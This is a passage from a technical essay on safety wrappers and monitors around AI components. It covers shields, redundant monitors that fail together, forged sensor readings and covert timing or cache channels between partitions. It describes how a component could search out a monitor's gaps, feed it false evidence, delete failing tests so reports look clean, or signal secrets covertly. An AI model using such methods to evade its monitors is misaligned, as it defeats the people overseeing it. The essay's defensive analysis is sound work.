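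Their Theorem 3 shows that memory isn't always enough. Designers would like a shield to keep every component within the overall limit and never to interfere with a component that would have stayed within it anyway. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system with five states in which no shield can do both.

In their example, the limit on the probability of harm is 50%, and chance sends the component left or right with equal probability. On each side, it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to lead to harm. A component that would choose the harmful action only on the left or only on the right has an overall risk of 50%, which is acceptable. A component that would choose it on both sides always causes harm.

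Suppose the component arrives on the left and proposes the harmful action. The shield can't observe what the component would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable component. If it allows the action, it must block the harmful action on the right to stay within the limit, which interferes with the other acceptable component. A single run doesn't give the shield enough information, because the risk also depends on what the component would have done in situations that never arose.

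The conflict arises only when designers tolerate some probability of harm. If the limit is zero, a classical shield has both properties. A component that would take a risky action anywhere already exceeds that limit, so observing one such choice is enough to justify blocking it.

Granting exceptions case by case can also break the overall risk limit. Suppose the shield starts each run by blocking both harmful actions, and allows an exception if that exception alone keeps the overall risk within 50%. Runs that go left and runs that go right would each get their exception, so every run would end in harm, even though the rules in force at any moment would have met the limit if they had applied to all runs. Heck and colleagues prove in general that a shield updated at every step in this way can let unsafe components through. Their method checks new exceptions together with all the earlier ones,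 and applies them only from the next run onwards.

Safe shields exist if designers accept some unnecessary interference. One kind assumes the worst about every path the component didn't take, but in tests it allowed little more than a classical shield. Another fixes how the permitted risk is divided, for instance by allowing the harmful action on the left and never on the right. In a power-management task with a 1% risk limit, the unprotected agent had a 47.9% risk, and a common variant of the δ-shield left it at 47.9%. Heck and colleagues' history-based shields kept it to 1% while allowing about 79% of the agent's actions, compared with 77% for the classical shield. The δ-shield did better with a randomly acting delivery drone, cutting the risk from 96.2% to 5.2%, but this was still above the 1% limit.

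Some methods limit the average error rate instead. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a learned monitor that predicts how safe an action will be and compares each prediction with what it observes one step later. Standard conformal prediction, a way of attaching error rates to black-box predictions, requires data whose order doesn't matter, but each state of a moving vehicle depends on the one before. The paper therefore uses an adaptive version, which becomes more cautious after an error and less cautious after a correct prediction.

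The underlying theorem limits the number of errors even if the data change over time. With a target of 5%, and both the starting error rate and the step size of the adjustment set to 0.05, it allows at most 520 errors in 10,000 steps. Selection can't break this limit, but the theorem doesn't control which steps the errors fall on, so a component that chose when to act could place them where they matter most. The errors are also defined relative to the learned estimate of safety, so even a perfect count wouldn't bound the number of collisions. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee soft.

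### Noise and the nearest failure

Engineers often test a system by adding random noise to its inputs. The failure rate can be tiny even when a disturbance much smaller than the noise would cause a failure if it pointed in the right direction. This difference in size grows with the number of values in the input.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) examine the effect in image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Let μ be the probability that the classifier gets the noisy image wrong. If μ is less than one half, a classical theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

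median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so −Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The theorem holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its error set.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary with all the errors on its far side. Only the component of the noise towards the boundary can carry an input across it, and that component has standard deviation σ however many dimensions the input has. If noise crosses the boundary once in a billion cases, the boundary must lie 6.0σ from the original input, because a normal variable exceeds 6.0 standard deviations about that often. Half of the noisy inputs are closer to the boundary than the original is, so they are less than 6.0σ from an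 error. By the theorem, no error region of another shape with the same failure rate can be further from the median noisy input.

The noise as a whole is much longer than 6.0σ because it moves the input a little in every direction. Its typical length in n dimensions is σ√n, or 100σ in 10,000 dimensions. A system can therefore fail on only one in a billion random disturbances of length 100σ, even though at least half of the noisy inputs lie within 6.0σ of a failure. An adversary who spread the 6.0σ evenly over all 10,000 numbers would change each by only 0.06σ, far less than the noise typically does.

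Reducing the failure rate barely increases the distance to the nearest failure. For that distance to reach 100σ for half of the noisy inputs, engineers would have to reduce the rate to about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴, which no amount of testing could confirm.

The theorem applies to noisy inputs, so the undisturbed input could lie much further from any failure, for example if only unusually long noise caused failures. In the neural networks that Ford and colleagues tested, however, the distances from clean images to errors roughly matched the flat-boundary prediction. When noise with a typical length of 31.4 was added to a panda photograph, one network mistook 0.1% of the noisy versions for a miniature poodle. A search that followed the network's gradients found a poodle error at a distance of 0.189 from the clean photograph, compared with a predicted 0.246. An attacker without the gradients would probably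 have needed many more tries, since the theorem shows only that a nearby failure exists.

The argument is less certain for other kinds of input. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which applies the same inequality to an artificial data set, warns that the relation between ordinary errors and nearby ones may be more complicated in real data. The uncertainty doesn't always favour the defender, since *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result under which nearby errors can exist even for a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary test data. A wrapper is most at risk when the monitor reads a long input that the component helps to produce, such as a plan of thousands of numbers.

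### Redundant monitors

The usual remedy for an unreliable check is to add a second one. If each of two monitors misses one bad command in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same bad command once in a million. Engineers use this calculation for hardware, where separate power supplies and electrical isolation make independence plausible. N-version programming applies it to software by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer most versions give.

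Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

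Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that the test statistic implies for independent failures. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed. The shared faults identified in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities, so being taught at the same university doesn't explain the shared failures.

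Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

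Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small application and showed that redundancy may help less than the independence calculation predicts, not that it fails to help. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that other researchers' experiments have confirmed the main conclusion.

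Butler and Finelli also calculate how much the probability of joint failure depends on assuming that versions fail independently. Suppose three versions vote once per second, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. Testing is unlikely to show whether the failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies about 10⁻¹⁰ joint failures per hour. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would probably not reveal any.

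A search can defeat two monitors even if they fail independently. Suppose each monitor has 1,024 gaps among the 2²⁰ commands of the earlier example, so that a random command gets past each with probability 1/1,024. If the failures are independent, a random command gets past both with probability 1/1,024 × 1/1,024, or 1/2²⁰. The monitors then share exactly one gap, and a component with good feedback can find it in about 20 tries. Independence guarantees a shared gap, because the product of two nonzero probabilities is never zero. To stop a searcher, the monitors must have no gap in common, and engineers would have to prove that they have none, because estimating each monitor's error rate can't establish this.

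Knight and Leveson close by suggesting that software designers follow the example of hardware designers, who don't rely on chance to make their designs fail differently. They look for failure modes that the designs share and change the designs to remove them. Such work may become more important now that extra versions are cheap. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the software blog The Shape of Code, reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with many versions of the same specification. Versions written by the same model, or by models trained on similar data, may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

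### Operating experience

A long record of safe use is often the most persuasive evidence for a wrapper, but for the most demanding requirements it takes far too long to build up, even when nothing is trying to make the system fail. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still about 114 years.

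Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the extreme requirement is nevertheless reasonable. If a critical aircraft system fails once in 10⁹ hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems. They also show that debugging brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the faults that remain are those that rarely cause failures.

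According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industry safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

These difficulties concern the number of demands, or occasions when the system has to work. How those demands are selected is a separate problem. The demands in an operating record normally come from ordinary use, and nobody chose them for their chance of causing a failure. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs must be statistically representative of those in operation, and that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. They note that the reliability of operating systems, for example, differs greatly between sites, and that engineers have no way to convert a figure measured in one environment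 into a figure for another.

Much of a wrapper's environment is the component it wraps. Developers may retrain that component every few months, and each new version can send the monitor a different mix of commands. A record from older versions is good evidence about the new one only if the new commands fall into the monitor's gaps no more often than the old ones did. That assumption may be fair after an ordinary bug fix, but it is much harder to defend if training rewarded the component for results just beyond the wrapper's limits.

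The rare faults that testing leaves behind matter more in this case. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Ordinary users would almost never encounter such a fault, and fixing it might even make the software worse if the repair introduced a new bug. A component that searches can trigger the same fault as soon as it finds the right combination of inputs, and how long that takes depends on the feedback it gets, not on how rarely the fault appears in ordinary use.

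## What if the component can influence what the monitor sees?

The no-bypass rule stops a component from commanding the motors directly, but the component may still affect the sensor readings that the monitor uses to estimate the state of the world. In the earlier example, the braking car stops in time because the monitor switches to the fallback at 36.4 m from the obstacle. If the monitor estimates 50 m when the true distance is 35 m, it leaves the controller in charge and the car may crash, even though the switching rule is correct.

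*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem in mobile networks. A learned controller shifts load between cells, the areas that base stations serve, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback before a cell overloads. Much of the monitor's information comes from customers' phones, which an adversary can buy.

Phone reports can contain random errors, such as a slight mismeasurement of the signal. These errors tend to average out, and engineers can measure how often they exceed a given size. But an attacker can also forge reports, and *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) argues that engineers cannot assume the attacker's errors are bounded or follow a probability distribution. Authentication helps by showing who sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way,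 but it doesn't help if the adversary controls the phone, because the phone can then sign false reports.

An adversary can also change the situation itself instead of falsifying reports. Someone with many phones can generate real traffic in one cell, and every report of it will be authentic and true. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the wrapper kept the network safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor saw the true load throughout and switched to the fallback correctly, but the fallback couldn't shed that much traffic, so the remedy in that case is a stronger fallback.

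A true reading is enough there because the load is itself the harm the wrapper has to prevent. Many measurements are only proxies for what people care about. If an AI model deletes the tests its program fails, the report that all remaining tests passed is authentic and accurate, but the program is still broken.

### How many false readings a monitor can tolerate

Suppose three sensors measure the car's distance from the obstacle, and an adversary controls at most one of them. The sensors it doesn't control are exact. Two sensors read 35 m and one reads 50 m. If the true distance were 50 m, two sensors would have to be false, so the distance must be 35 m, and the fallback takes over. With only two sensors, one reading 35 m and the other 50 m, either could be false, and it is impossible to tell which from the readings.

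To tolerate one false sensor, the monitor therefore needs enough sensors to determine the distance even after losing any two. The number doubles because the adversary doesn't have to forge every reading that contradicts the false distance. If it controls q sensors, it can leave another q contradictory readings in place, because the monitor can't rule out that those are the forged ones. The monitor can therefore confuse any two situations that differ in at most 2q sensor readings.

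Fawzi and colleagues proved this condition for linear systems, in which the sensors may measure different things and the monitor combines their readings over time. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out that, as a consequence, nobody can reliably reconstruct the state once the adversary controls half or more of the sensors.

Al-Eryani applies the condition to runtime assurance. If an adversary corrupts q channels and the measurements are noiseless, the safety guarantee holds if and only if the safety-relevant state can still be determined after removing any 2q channels. The proof that this condition is necessary covers monitors that leave the component in control until the state has left a fixed trigger range, and it assumes that the component can steer the system into the state that the false readings conceal. The component could not do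 this in a version of the network with only one or two actuators, so the proof doesn't apply there.

His main example is a ring of six cells, with six channels from phones and two or more trusted counters inside the base stations. Phones can influence the counts by generating real traffic but cannot forge them.

| What the monitor must determine | Trusted counters | Channels the adversary may corrupt | Corrupted channels tolerated |
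|---|---|---|---|
| Load of every cell | 2 | Any | 1 |
| Whether one particular cell is overloaded | 2 | Any | 2 |
| Whether the total load is too high | 2 | Any | 3 |
| Load of every cell | 3 | Any | 2 |
| Load of every cell | 3 | Phone reports only | 6 |

A monitor can tolerate more corruption if it only has to track a coarser fact, such as the total load. Two patterns of load may produce the same readings but also have the same total, so confusing them does no harm if the monitor guards only the total. The gain depends on the network and on which fact the monitor guards. Across 32 layouts, guarding the total instead of every cell raised the number of corruptions the monitor could tolerate in 78%, but it never helped when the cells formed a chain. Guarding the total is also useful only if the total is what matters, since a network with an acceptable total can still have an overloaded cell.

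The number of false channels the monitor can tolerate jumps from 2 to 6 because three trusted counters are enough to determine every cell's load. The monitor can then ignore the phones, so all six phone channels may be false. With two counters, it still needs some phone reports, and it can tolerate no more than 1 false channel, even given that the adversary can corrupt only phones.

These integers are sensitive to small estimation errors. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's behaviour from data, with an error of about 0.14%, the exact test gave a tolerance of three corrupted channels when the true number was one. The error made indistinguishable states appear slightly different, though the difference was far too small to detect through real measurement noise. Engineers should therefore state how large a difference must be for two states to count as distinguishable.

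### Why the failure is abrupt

Random error makes a monitor worse gradually. If distance sensors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 m each, averaging three readings reduces the standard deviation to about 0.58 m, and averaging two reduces it to about 0.71 m. Engineers can make up for a lost sensor with a slightly larger safety distance.

Having two exact sensors instead of three matters much more when one of them is forged. Three sensors still give the correct distance, however wrong the forged reading is, while two allow an error of any size. A larger safety distance can't cover an unlimited error. More precise sensors and more computing power don't help either, because the same two readings can occur whichever sensor is forged.

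Al-Eryani simulated an adversary with two corrupted channels in the network that tolerates one. In the worst case, the monitor always selected the possible state that the adversary preferred. It never switched to the fallback, and the load deviation reached 52.9 times the safe limit. A common least-squares estimate, which blends all the readings, was less misleading, and the monitor that used it switched in time. The attack also assumed exact knowledge of the network. When the adversary's model was wrong by 1%, the forged readings were inconsistent enough to be detected in 92% of trials. An adversary's ignorance can therefore make detection likely, but it doesn't guarantee it.

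### The price of ambiguity

Wan and colleagues prove a more general limit in their Theorem 2, which doesn't require a linear system. Take two situations and an action that is viable in one but not in the other. Let α be the monitor's error rate, the probability that it admits a nonviable action in the dangerous situation. Let β be its rate of needless refusal, the probability that it rejects the action in the harmless one. Let δ measure how well the evidence distinguishes the situations, from 0 if it has the same distribution in both to 1 if it always tells them apart. Then

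α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose the action is full acceleration, which is dangerous if the obstacle is 35 m away and harmless if it is 50 m away, and the monitor receives identical evidence in both situations. Any monitor must then admit the action with the same probability p in both. Its error rate is at least p and its rate of needless refusal is 1 − p, so the two add up to at least 1. A monitor that may err in at most 1% of dangerous cases must therefore refuse at least 99% of harmless ones. If the evidence distinguishes the situations with δ = 0.3, it must still refuse at least 69% of harmless ones.

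Further observation helps only if it carries some information. For a standard model with random noise, Wan and colleagues show that

δ ≤ ½ · √T · s

where T is the number of readings and s is the largest difference between the two situations in a single reading, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If s is 0.02, δ can be at most 0.1 after 100 readings and at most 0.5 after 2,500. If a forgery makes s zero, δ stays at zero however long the monitor waits.

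Safe operation is still possible despite the theorem. Engineers may be able to prove in advance that the dangerous situation cannot arise. Or the monitor can admit only actions that are viable in every situation it can't rule out. At 20 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² or harder is viable at both 35 m and 50 m, so a controller that proposes this can stay in charge. If no proposal is viable in both situations, the fallback has to take over.

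### Sensors that fail together

Extra sensors help only if a single cause can't corrupt several of them. Airbus airliners have three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle gets too high. This protection is a wrapper around the pilots' commands.

On a flight from Bilbao in 2014, two of an A321's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at almost the same angle during the climb, according to the German accident investigators, BFU (2015). As the aircraft sped up, the angle that triggers its stall protection fell below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute while he pulled back on the stick. About a minute later, the computers rejected the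 third sensor because its reading differed from theirs. The crew recovered and landed safely. The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* attributes the jam to freezing water and describes the pitch down as "per design".

The same kind of failure can also keep the protection from working when the crew needs it. In 2008 an A320 crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarizing the French investigation, reports that water had entered at least two of the three sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft, probably without masking the sensors properly. Two sensors froze at normal cruising angles. When the crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the protection, it did not activate.

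In both cases two of three sensors were wrong, which is one more than three sensors can tolerate. Nobody planned the errors, but a shared cause made two sensors agree on a false value, as an adversary would have wanted. A fourth identical sensor might have frozen as well. The European aviation regulator reported that all of an A330's angle-of-attack sensors had jammed during one climb, and suspected that a type of mounting plate had contributed (EASA, 2012).

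The same applies to learned monitors. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a model's evaluation of another system is weaker evidence when the two aren't sufficiently independent. A second language model checking the first is therefore an extra sensor only to the extent that its mistakes have different causes.

### Forced fallback

A cautious monitor can consider every state that fits the readings, given the assumed number of corrupted channels, and switch if any of those states lies outside the trigger range. Al-Eryani proves that without noise such a monitor never misses a state that has left the range. In the simulated attack, it switched at step 13, and the load deviation peaked at 58% of the limit. The monitor had to project its estimate forward, because the estimate requires a series of readings and is out of date by the time it is ready. A version without this projection failed to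 keep the network safe.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies the same principle to systems that estimate their state with a neural network. Verification software calculates how far disturbances to the network's input could shift the estimate, and the wrapper adjusts each command to be safe throughout that range.

The wrapper's protection reduces availability, the share of time in which the advanced controller can work. If a car has two distance sensors and always trusts the shorter reading, an adversary who forges one reading can make the car brake on an empty road. Al-Eryani shows that below the 2q condition, an adversary who can push the system to the edge of the trigger range can force the fallback at will, and no monitor that reads only those channels can prevent it. The wrapper turns a hidden safety failure into a visible loss of service, which is usually better, but it lets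 the adversary control when the system works.

A forced fallback can be disruptive when it affects many systems at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion in some places. Waymo then paused its service in the area. No attacker was involved, but anyone able to trigger these requests deliberately could disable a fleet without making any car drive dangerously.

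Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. In Theorem 2's terms, better evidence raises δ, which allows fewer needless refusals at the same error rate. Telling the cars to be less cautious without giving them this information would lower β but could raise α.

### Monitors that read only messages

Some proposed monitors judge AI agents by their messages alone, for example by checking whether the agents' reports agree. According to Al-Eryani's Proposition 3, such a monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, because the adversary can reach everything it reads. He tested a monitor of this kind on five agents. When one agent was simply wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all the agents reasoned correctly from corrupted data, no score fell below 0.48, even though the load deviation reached 35 times the limit.

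The result also applies to a monitor that reads only an AI model's explanations, summaries or progress reports. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes a related concern, that an AI system could manipulate several measurements to create the illusion of a good outcome. Agreement among the measurements would then be weak evidence of a good outcome, since the system may have produced all of them.

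Zero tolerance describes the worst case. A real model may be bad at keeping a false account consistent, so reading its messages can catch many problems. But δ then depends on the model's skill and behaviour, and training against the monitor could reduce δ.

A stronger monitor needs the equivalent of the base-station counters, such as a record of opened files kept by an operating system that the model cannot alter. Such records settle only narrow questions, but the model can't change the answers by describing its actions differently. The monitor can still use the model's messages safely if they can only make it stricter. For example, Wan and colleagues describe a wrapper that allows an action only if it is on both a certified list and the component's own list of suggestions, so a false suggestion can remove options but never add a dangerous one.

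## Does a partition built to contain faults also contain a component that exploits shared hardware?

A log that a model must not be able to alter is reliable only if the isolation around it holds. If the model and the monitor share a computer, that isolation is a partition, which avionics engineers designed to contain faults. A wrapper around an AI model may also need to keep information secret. Some monitors rely on a secret key or randomly chosen checks, which stop working if the model learns them. A model that handles confidential data should also be unable to pass it to a program with network access.

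In his 1999 report on partitioning, Rushby finds that fault containment and security overlap, but that each forbids some things the other permits.

### Leftover data and altered timing

Suppose programs A and B take turns on a processor and share an area of scratch memory. B starts afresh at each turn, and engineers have verified that it works correctly whatever the scratch memory contains. This arrangement contains faults, because nothing A leaves behind can affect B's results, but it is not secure, because B could read what A left. For the same reason, a security kernel must clear the processor's registers between turns, while a safety kernel can sometimes leave them uncleared.

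The difference arises because engineers designing for fault containment trust a working B to look after its own interests, so they check only whether a faulty A can harm it. Security engineers trust neither program. Aviation rules reflect the narrower concern. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) points out that DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, forbids one component from contaminating another's code or data but does not forbid eavesdropping. For ordinary memory this omission is easy to fix, since the hardware that blocks writes can block reads too.

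Rushby finds that fault containment has stricter requirements for timing than security does. Security engineers often tolerate a channel that carries information through timing if they can slow it enough, typically to less than 10 bits per second, by adding random delays or making clocks less precise. A strict partition may have no such channel, because the channel would mean that one partition can change another's timing. The security remedies would also harm a real-time system, since random delays make it less predictable.

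Blasum's *Partitioning in Safety and Security* reverses Rushby's ranking and treats security as more demanding than safety. It argues that safety needs only an upper limit on how long an operation takes, while security needs the operation to take the same time every time. The disagreement is mostly about what safety means. Rushby's *Partitioning in Protection* reproduces two definitions used in aircraft certification. A component is strictly protected from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and safely protected if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. Rushby's comparison concerns strict protection, and Blasum's concerns safe protection.

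A brake controller with a deadline of 10 milliseconds might finish in 4 or 7 milliseconds, depending on what its neighbour does. It is then safely protected but not strictly protected. Both times meet the deadline, so the variation can't cause an accident, but the neighbour can use it to send a message.

### One bit through a time slice

In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program use confidential data without leaking it. Blocking the program's access to files and the network is not enough, because it may still leak data through a covert channel, a path that the designers did not intend to carry information.

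Rushby's report retells one of Lampson's examples, in which one process leaks secret bits to another that shares its processor. Suppose they take turns of up to 10 milliseconds. To send a 1, the sender uses its whole turn, and to send a 0, it gives up the processor at once. The receiver reads a clock at the end of each of its turns and at the start of the next. A gap of 10 milliseconds means 1, and a gap close to zero means 0. If both bits are equally common, the pair can send about 67 bits per second. The sender never touches the receiver's memory or exceeds its share of processor time, so no access check fails.

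Other covert channels use stored information. Suppose a file system keeps users' files private but requires every file name to be unique. A process with secret data can send one bit by choosing whether to create a file under a prearranged name. Another process can learn the bit by trying to create a file with the same name and seeing whether it gets an error. This channel also matters for fault containment, since a bug in one partition could stop another from creating the files it needs.

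The message itself matters less for fault containment. Rushby considers it implausible that a fault would cause covert communication, because the sender and receiver must cooperate. A bug might make a program end its turn early, but the program in the next partition would have no reason to time the gap and read it as a bit. This reasoning is sound for bugs but fails once both programs may be working for the same adversary. Two copies of one AI model might even settle on a code without communicating beforehand, depending on the model.

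### Why watching one run cannot establish secrecy

A monitor could watch the component's output and block anything that reveals the secret. But whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the component would have done if the secret had been different. Consider four components that each know a secret bit and output one bit:

| Component | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
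|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier | 0 | 1 |
| Reverser | 1 | 0 |

A component with a constant output reveals nothing about the secret, while one that copies or reverses the secret reveals it completely. Suppose the secret is 1 and the monitor sees the output 1. The component that copies the secret and the one that always outputs 1 would both produce this run, so the monitor must either allow it for both or block it for both.

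Rushby explains the difficulty in terms of sets. Most requirements on software are properties, meaning sets of acceptable runs, and a program is correct if every run belongs to the set. Secrecy is a requirement on the whole collection of runs, so it is a set of sets of runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later named such requirements hyperproperties. Schneider had shown in 2000 that a monitor that watches a single run and can only stop it can enforce only rules that a run breaks at some identifiable moment. Such a monitor can enforce "never write outside your own memory" but not "do not reveal the secret". Heck and colleagues' shields had a similar limit, because the risk they had to control also depended on runs that never took place.

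A wrapper can still protect the secret by enforcing a stricter rule than secrecy requires. It can withhold the secret from the component or replace every output with a constant. Either rule works for every component, but also restricts components that would have revealed nothing.

A standard way of proving software correct works for ordinary properties but can fail for secrecy. Engineers often write a specification, prove that it has the property they want, and then show that it allows every run of the finished program. Suppose a specification allows the output to be 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. The specification reveals nothing about the secret, but it also allows every run of a program that copies a secret 0 or 1 to the output. Rushby describes a partial solution by A. W. Roscoe, which requires everything that an observer at a given security level can see to be deterministic. The program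 then has no free choice that could depend on the secret.

### Messages between real-time partitions

Modern real-time systems have working channels of this kind. *TimeDice* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues) studies schedulers that give each partition a budget of processor time, such as 8 milliseconds in every 50. These schedulers run the highest-priority partition that has work to do and budget left. A high-priority sender can therefore delay a low-priority receiver by using its whole budget, or let it run sooner by using as little as possible. The receiver infers the bit by timing its own task.

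In the test, three other partitions created noise by running for varying lengths of time. The receiver still identified 95.7% of the bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the processor was less busy, it got 98.6%. The channel also worked in a model self-driving car, whose path planner knew the car's precise location but was not supposed to share it. The planner sent bits to the data logger with 95.2% accuracy. Every partition could still use all the processor time it was entitled to, so the budget guarantee never failed.

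The countermeasure, TimeDice, makes the schedule partly random. About once every millisecond, it may let a lower-priority partition go first, after checking that every higher-priority partition will still get its full budget in time. On the model car, this cut the accuracy to 56.3%. In the five-partition test, the channel's capacity fell from 0.8–0.9 bits per observation to 0.1–0.2. At one observation every 150 milliseconds, that is from 5 or 6 bits per second to roughly 1.

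Even the unprotected channel was slower than the 10 bits per second that security engineers have often accepted. With ideal coding, it could still leak a 128-bit key in under half a minute, and TimeDice's randomized schedule would extend that to two or three minutes. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend TimeDice for information that loses its value faster than the channel can send it, which may include a vehicle's current position but not a monitor's long-term key.

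TimeDice's main drawback is slower response times. The car's steering task took 23.2 milliseconds on average instead of 10.6, with a deadline of 50. The slowest measured response of its behaviour controller rose from 10.0 to 18.0 milliseconds, close to its deadline of 20. All the car's tasks still met their deadlines, but TimeDice guarantees only the partitions' budgets, so a task with little slack in another system might miss its deadline. Choosing the schedule took 0.17% of processor time with five partitions and 2.3% with twenty.

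In *Blinder*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, designed for a related channel, that hides the other partitions' behaviour by controlling the order in which each partition runs its own tasks. It works only if the partitions have no accurate clock. *TimeDice* reports that when the method was tried against its channel with a clock available, the accuracy stayed at about 96%.

The traditional avionics arrangement does better here. The ARINC 653 standard provides for a fixed timetable, in which each partition runs at set times whether or not the others have work to do. If a sender finishes early, the processor sits idle and the receiver's schedule doesn't change. This closes the scheduling channel completely, whatever software runs in either partition. The idle time is wasted, which is one reason newer systems use flexible budgets.

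### Caches and time protection

A fixed timetable controls when programs run but not how fast they run. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If the sender fills a shared cache during its turn, it pushes out the receiver's data, and the receiver's next memory accesses take longer. Neither program can read the other's data through the cache, but the receiver can infer from its own access times how the sender used the cache.

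Even a machine-checked proof of memory separation can leave timing channels open. The microkernel seL4 has such proofs that it enforces integrity and confidentiality. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), they rule out storage channels through the state that the kernel tracks, but do not address timing channels.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information could leak between two programs through an experimental version of seL4. The programs had separate parts of the cache but shared the kernel. One sent signals by making one of three kernel calls or doing nothing, and the other received them by counting its own cache misses. The channel carried 0.79 bits per 2-millisecond round, or 395 bits per second. When each program had its own copy of the kernel, the measured leak fell to 0.0006 bits per round, which the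 researchers treat as negligible.

Their full method divides the larger caches between partitions and empties the small caches inside each processor core whenever the kernel switches partitions. Emptying a cache takes longer if a program has changed more of its contents, so a program can send a message by varying how long the switch takes. On an Arm processor, this channel carried 1.4 bits per observation. The kernel therefore waits after each switch until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the slowest case. This puts Blasum's requirement into practice, since an upper limit on switching time would be enough for safety but would leave the channel open.

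The protection had little effect on the speed of whole programs because partitions switched only every 10 milliseconds. On an Intel processor, each switch took about 30 microseconds instead of a fraction of a microsecond, while emptying all the caches took 271 microseconds. With another program constantly probing the caches, the benchmarks ran at most 5.5% slower than on the unprotected system. One ran nearly 6% faster because the probing program could no longer push the benchmark's data out of the cache.

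The method also stopped a leak that needs no cooperation from the sender. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack in which one program works out another's secret key by watching how it uses the shared cache while decrypting a file. Dividing the cache hid all of this activity from the spying program. This matters for a wrapper because a monitor that uses a secret key could otherwise reveal it by working normally.

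Some channels remained. On the Intel processor, one cache still leaked 0.05 bits per observation, down from 2.7. The researchers attributed most of this to circuitry that fetches data in advance, because switching it off reduced the leak to 0.006 bits. They also had to assume that the sender and receiver never run simultaneously on different cores. Programs that do can signal through the memory bus, the shared connection to main memory, and the researchers thought this was probably impossible to prevent on the hardware of the time.

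Software alone therefore cannot provide the guarantee. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that engineers could prove these channels are absent on hardware that meets a stated contract. If a processor does not meet the contract, engineers could learn little from the proof about what leaks.

### Bit flips that a program can cause

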